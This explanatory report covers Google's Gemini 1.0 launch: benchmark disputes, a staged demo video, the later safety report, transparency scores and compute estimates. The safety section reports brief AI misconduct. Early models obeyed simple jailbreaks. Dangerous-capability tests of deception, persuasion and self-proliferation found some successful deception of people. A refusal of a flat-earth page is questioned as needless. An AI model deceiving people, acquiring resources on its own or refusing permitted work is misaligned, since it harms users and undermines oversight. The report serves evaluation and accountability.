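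Google's 71.8% could still be correct despite their result. GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.5% in the same test, about six points below OpenAI's own figure, so the set-up seems to have produced low scores generally. Google may also have tested a different version of Pro. It labelled only some results as coming from instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the MMLU score came from Pro before post-training. Developers, however, received the finished product, with its refusals and filters. Chan notes that OpenAI had found post-training could lower benchmark scores even though people preferred the answers.

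The outside test was more useful to anyone choosing a model in December 2023 because it covered Pro, the version they could use. It supports the view that Pro was roughly on par with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it gives no information about Ultra.

Google replied to VentureBeat by citing its own results table, in which Pro beats GPT-3.5, and quoting at length from its discussion of contamination. It did not address the researchers' method or explain why their scores were lower. Google also repeated the comparison of 90.04% with 86.4%, about two weeks after critics had objected to it.

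### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

Many people first saw Gemini in a six-minute video that Google released with the announcement. In it, a person talks to Gemini while drawing a duck, making hand gestures and shuffling cups on a table. Gemini seems to watch, and it answers aloud almost at once. Pichai promoted the video on X as the best way to understand the model's abilities. After watching it, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, wondered whether a later Gemini might contribute to the discussion at a board meeting within a year.

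Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023) reports that a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had made the demonstration by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Gemini had not processed live video or speech. Google dubbed in the voice later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

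Google had explained much of this on the day of the launch. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post for developers, showed the pictures and typed prompts behind several scenes. Gemini described a photograph of a fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when it received pictures of all three hand positions together with the words "Hint: it's a game."

Gemini needed more help with the cup trick. The prompt described the three positions and gave two worked examples, each with pictures of a swap and a line of text recording where the ball was. Gemini then followed a third swap correctly. Chen admitted that Gemini sometimes made mistakes when the person swapped two empty cups. The prompt for a game of guessing countries on a map also began with an example round.

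These are real abilities, and a model that can learn a game from one or two examples is useful. But following a ball through live video without instructions is much harder than updating a written record from labelled pictures.

The video carried two disclosures, which the law firm Kelley Drye later described. Text at the start read "Sequences shortened throughout." The YouTube description, which viewers had to expand, added that Google had reduced the delay and shortened Gemini's answers. Neither disclosure mentioned still images or typed prompts. A link led to the developer post, but most viewers had no reason to follow it.

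Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's other technical lead, defended the video the next day, writing that it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. He also posted a plainer recording, in which Gemini took four or five seconds to reply to a still image and typed text. Sissie Hsiao, who ran Bard, went further on 11 December and called the video "completely real", according to Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. She meant that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts.

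The developer post makes it believable that Gemini produced answers like those in the video. But Hsiao's defence does not address the main complaint, that Google had shown a spoken conversation over live video when none had taken place. Vinyals more accurately described the video as an illustration, and Google could have included that description on screen.

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising, later opened an inquiry as part of its routine monitoring into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (12 September 2024) reports that Google agreed to remove the standalone video from search results and not to post it elsewhere, but kept it available alongside the post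 that explains how Google made it. The division closed the case without ruling on whether the video was misleading, though for compliance purposes it treats the claims as if it had recommended that Google drop them.

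## What became known after the launch, 2024 to 2026

### Ultra reaches the public

Google opened Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024, two months after announcing it. As Hsiao announced in *Bard becomes Gemini* (2024), the company renamed its chatbot Gemini and put Ultra in a new version called Gemini Advanced. The upgrade cost $20 a month, according to AARP's *In the AI Arms Race, Google Bard Morphs Into Gemini*. The free version continued to use Pro.

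In the headline of Liedtke's *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini* (2024), Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, each insist that their own company's AI was best. McKay wrote in *Google Rebrands Bard as Gemini, Launches Paid Plan and Mobile App* that people in blind evaluations preferred Gemini Advanced to its leading competitors. Google later published more detailed ratings of the chatbot in the revised version of *Gemini*, but these ratings compare it only with Google's own systems.

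Raters compared pairs of coding answers side by side and scored their preference from −1.5 to 1.5, with zero meaning no preference. Ultra averaged 0.13 against Pro, and Pro averaged 0.19 against the September 2023 version of Bard, which ran on PaLM 2. On this test, the paid upgrade from Pro to Ultra was a smaller improvement than the earlier free upgrade from PaLM 2 to Pro.

Ultra had a clearer advantage on prompts that contained several instructions at once.

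| Model | Single instructions followed | Prompts with every instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Pro | 77.8% | 38.5% |
| Ultra | 87.4% | 54.1% |

The scores in the second column are much lower because one missed instruction fails the whole prompt. A model that follows each instruction 87.4% of the time, with its misses spread at random, would complete a five-instruction prompt about half the time. Google designed these prompts to be hard. The results are decent evidence that Ultra was better than Pro, but they don't show how Ultra compared with GPT-4.

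### What Google added to its report

In the revised report, Google left the architecture and data chapters almost unchanged, added a long chapter on post-training, and greatly expanded the safety chapter.

Google explained that it had post-trained Gemini in two variants, the Apps models for the chatbot and the API models for developers. Both started from the same pre-trained models, but the chatbot also had software that filtered and ranked answers and connected the model to services such as Google Maps. Researchers who tested Pro through the API were therefore testing a different system from the one people used in the chatbot.

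Before the reinforcement learning, Google collected prompts typical of real use and trained the model on good example answers written by experts or other models. It also used people's ratings of alternative answers to train a reward model, which can score Gemini's answers automatically by predicting how much people will like them.

Google also trained the models to write short pieces of code that call tools. The system runs the code and returns the result, and the model continues from there. In a test on an early version of Pro, tool use raised the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from 69.7% to 80.1%. On RealTime QA, which asks about current events, the score rose from 39.2% to 70.8%. The second gain is unsurprising, since a model without search can hardly know about events after its training.

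The chapter on post-training gives some support to press reports that trouble with languages other than English had delayed Gemini. Google wrote that extending the chatbot from English to more than 40 languages had "imposed research challenges in data quality". It addressed these partly by adapting English examples to local culture, for instance by replacing the president of the United States with the prime minister of Japan. Raters preferred the chatbot with Pro to the older Bard in all five languages for which Google gave results, but all five are widely spoken. Google did not connect any of this with the launch date.

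In December, Google reported that its work on factuality had cut Pro's rate of inaccurate answers from 7.9% to 3.4%. The revised report also changed these figures to 6.7% and 3.8%, a reduction of 43% instead of 57%, though Google still described the rate as "halved". The margins of error do not overlap, so the improvement is very probably real.

Google also showed how much post-training had contributed to Ultra's image results. Before post-training, Ultra scored 74.5% on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and 76.6% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about science diagrams, both below GPT-4V's scores. Post-training added about three points to each and put Ultra ahead. Google thought the gain came mostly from following instructions better, so that answers matched the form the benchmark expected. The comparison is fair because GPT-4V was also a finished model, but these two narrow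 wins probably came more from the format of Ultra's answers than from better vision.

### The promised safety results

In December Google had promised more detail on safety before Ultra became generally available. For chatbot users, the revised report with this detail came late or only just in time, because it uses the chatbot's new name, which Google introduced on the day it released Ultra. Developers were still waiting for general access when Google wrote the revised text, so for them it was on time. Google also included a model card for Ultra, although in December it had described such cards as internal documents. But it gave most of the safety results without numbers.

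Google wrote adversarial prompts in 12 languages to test for harmful text and ran the models without the filters that protect users. It reported that violations of its policies had fallen over time but did not give the rates. Ultra and Pro performed similarly, and both needed the most improvement on medical advice and harassment.

Early Gemini models gave answers that broke Google's policies when testers combined a harmful picture with a question about it. Gemini had been trained on text and images together, but safety training on text alone did not carry over to pictures, so Google had to build separate safety examples with images.

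Google gave a few figures on bias and toxicity. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the average bias score was close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. On harmless prompts from Real Toxicity Prompts, the average toxicity score during training was about 6%. Google warned that large models now score close to 99% on most of its bias tests, so a good result is weak evidence of fairness. It also found that Gemini worked worse on pictures from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. When asked, the models would guess things about people that a photograph could not show, such as their level of education.

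In one example of how Google balanced safety against helpfulness, a user asks for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard writes the page, while Gemini with Pro calls the request ethically questionable and suggests reliable scientific sources. Google labelled Gemini's answer "safer and more helpful". It is safer, but the older answer would have been more helpful to someone writing a parody.

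Early versions of the model had also been vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, and had complied with requests that promoted violence and self-harm. Google wrote that it had addressed this in later versions. To test Gemini Advanced, 164 employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations. Groups of users and security specialists outside the company also tested it.

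Independent groups also tested a December 2023 version of Ultra over several weeks. They could prompt the model and read its answers, but had no access to its parameters or training data. They mostly worked with the safety filters on, because Google wanted the tests to resemble ordinary use. Testing with filters on suits a product evaluation, but it can hide what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The safety chapter does not report the groups' findings and still does not name them.

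### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The revised report summarises the dangerous-capability tests that Google had only mentioned in December. They cover five areas.

| Area | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Solve hacking exercises with access to a command line; find vulnerabilities in source code | Ultra solved various entry-level exercises; all models struggled with long ones; accuracy on source code was "notably low" |
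| Persuasion and deception | Influence or deceive people in one-to-one conversations | Some successes, mixed overall |
| Self-proliferation | Acquire resources and improve themselves, acting as autonomous agents | Not close to succeeding on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Notice and change the computer systems around them when this would help | Generally failed without hints |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Answer questions about hazardous materials and weapons | Unlikely to give information leading to catastrophic harm |

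Google wrote 50 adversarial questions for each of three areas of risk: biological, radiological and nuclear. Experts judged how accurate the model's answers were and how far a non-expert could act on them. For chemical risks, Google used more than 360 questions with fixed answers and marked them without human raters. This is a weaker test of danger, because answering factual questions about a chemical is different from helping someone misuse it.

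The persuasion result deserves the most attention, because persuasion is the one area where the models sometimes succeeded against real people. The failures elsewhere are reassuring about Gemini 1.0 as Google tested it. But an agent's success depends partly on the software and instructions around it, and the same model might have got further with a better set-up. The summary has no success rates, so readers can't tell how close the models came to succeeding. Google promised more detail in a separate paper, and *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* followed in March 2024.

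### A transparency score

In May 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 14 AI developers on how much they had disclosed about their models (Bommasani, Klyman et al., *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024). They used 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company reveals the size of its training data. Google scored 47 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, ranking 12th. The average was 58, and OpenAI scored 49 for GPT-4.

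| Category | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0% | 34% |
| Labour | 29% | 50% |
| Computing power | 14% | 51% |
| Methods | 75% | 79% |
| Model basics | 83% | 89% |
| Model access | 67% | 81% |
| Capabilities | 80% | 89% |
| Risks | 43% | 47% |
| Mitigations | 40% | 31% |
| Distribution | 57% | 77% |
| Usage policy | 100% | 76% |
| Feedback | 67% | 60% |
| Impact | 29% | 15% |

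Google lost the most points on the inputs to the model. It met none of the ten data indicators, although it had met two of them for an earlier model in October 2023. It scored above average on usage policy and measures to reduce risk. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial reason to document capabilities and basic features, because customers need that information. Disclosing data, however, can expose a company to lawsuits if the data includes copyrighted or private work.

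The researchers are very unlikely to have missed anything Google had published, because each company submitted its own report and had several weeks to contest its scores. Companies could also earn points by disclosing new information during the process, but Google provided nothing about Ultra's data that met any of the ten indicators.

The total is a cruder measure than the category scores because it counts every indicator equally, so a clear usage policy can offset missing information about the training data. For interpreting Ultra's benchmark results, the score of zero for data matters more than the total of 47.

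### Errors in the MMLU test

Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (June 2024) that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the test behind Google's headline claim, contain errors. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects and traced them to their original sources where possible. They looked for unclear questions or options, and for questions with no correct answer, several correct answers or the wrong answer marked as correct.

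Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of its sampled questions. Many of the errors across subjects came from careless copying. In college chemistry, software had split some questions incorrectly, turning part of the question into option A and dropping the real option D. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include.

If the estimate is right, about 900 of the test questions are faulty, while Ultra's lead over the human figure was about 34 questions. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the faulty ones would score about 95%. The errors make the comparison less meaningful, but they don't necessarily favour Ultra. The human estimate did not come from people taking MMLU, so faulty questions could lower Ultra's score without affecting the human one.

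Gema and colleagues also found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on sound ones. They suggested that the models might have memorised the expected answers, which would be a sign of contamination. For law, there is a simpler explanation. They counted some law questions as faulty because the questions assume American law without specifying it, and a model that makes the same assumption will often pick the expected answer.

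Their evidence that the errors change the ranking of models is weaker. On virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first once they removed the faulty questions. But only 43 questions remained, and one correct answer separated first place from fifth.

The score changes in human sexuality are too large for faulty questions to explain. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% on all questions to 94% on the sound ones, while GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Faulty questions could cause either change only if they were even more common in this subject than in virology. The scores on all questions came from a separate evaluation project, so differences between the two test runs are a more likely cause. Refusals could be one such difference, since the Carnegie Mellon researchers who tested Gemini Pro in December 2023 found that it refused questions in the same subject.

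The estimate of faulty questions is more reliable than the rankings because it comes from checking the questions directly. Where three annotators checked the same questions, they agreed almost perfectly on formal logic and fairly well on virology.

### Estimating Ultra's computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Google used about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train Ultra, roughly 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. It marks the figure as low-precision.

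The estimate combines known details of Google's hardware with a calculation from benchmark scores. For the calculation, Epoch AI takes models whose training computation is known and fits an S-shaped curve relating computation to score on each benchmark. It then finds the computation that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. When Epoch tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

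The method is especially weak for Ultra because the model's scores depended heavily on how Google prompted it. If Google's reported scores overstated Ultra's ability, the benchmark calculation would overestimate its training computation. The estimate would be too low if Ultra learned less efficiently than the models used to fit the curve. The hardware details provide some check on both errors.

With the 120N² rule of thumb, Epoch's figure also gives a rough estimate of N, the number of parameters in Ultra:

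N ≈ √(5 × 10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 650 billion

At 20 tokens per parameter, this gives about 13 trillion tokens. If the estimate of training computation is off by a factor of 2.2 either way, the size would be between about 440 and 960 billion parameters. The true range is wider, because Google may not have followed this ratio or may have used a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

Epoch's estimate fits what Google wrote about the scale of training. Two pods of Google's chips, running at half their top speed, would need about 17 months for that many operations, so Google probably used many more than two. Ten pods would need a little over 100 days.

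Epoch AI estimated Ultra's training computation as part of a search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that matters for regulation under the European Union's AI Act. Ultra would have used about five times that many. The estimate makes it very likely that Ultra exceeded the threshold, but it is too imprecise to establish how much more computation Google used than OpenAI.

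The same list gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later Google model, which is about a third of Ultra's figure. If that is roughly right, Google soon got strong results from much less training compute. Both estimates have large errors, so the real gap could be much smaller.

### Google's disclosures by 2025

The next edition of the transparency index came out in December 2025 and scored Google on Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Wan, Klyman and colleagues report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that Google's score fell by six points, to 41. The average fell further, from 58 to about 41, so Google moved from near the bottom of the table to the middle.

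The researchers had changed the indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and changed which companies they scored, so the fall does not prove that Google had become more secretive. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Google failed every indicator for information about the model itself. One of these indicators requires the model's size, its architecture, and the kinds of input and output it handles, so withholding the size may have been enough to lose that point.

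Google also took longer to publish documentation than it had for Gemini 1.0. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI notes that the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 were significantly delayed. A late report is a problem even if it is thorough, because people start relying on a model before they can read about its tests and risks.

Other developers did no better on average. Stanford HAI concluded in its *AI Index Report 2026* that transparency across the industry declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

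Regulation had done little to change this by the end of 2025. Companies that had signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act scored slightly higher than the rest, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to disclosures about how people may use the models. Training data remained among the subjects companies disclosed least about.
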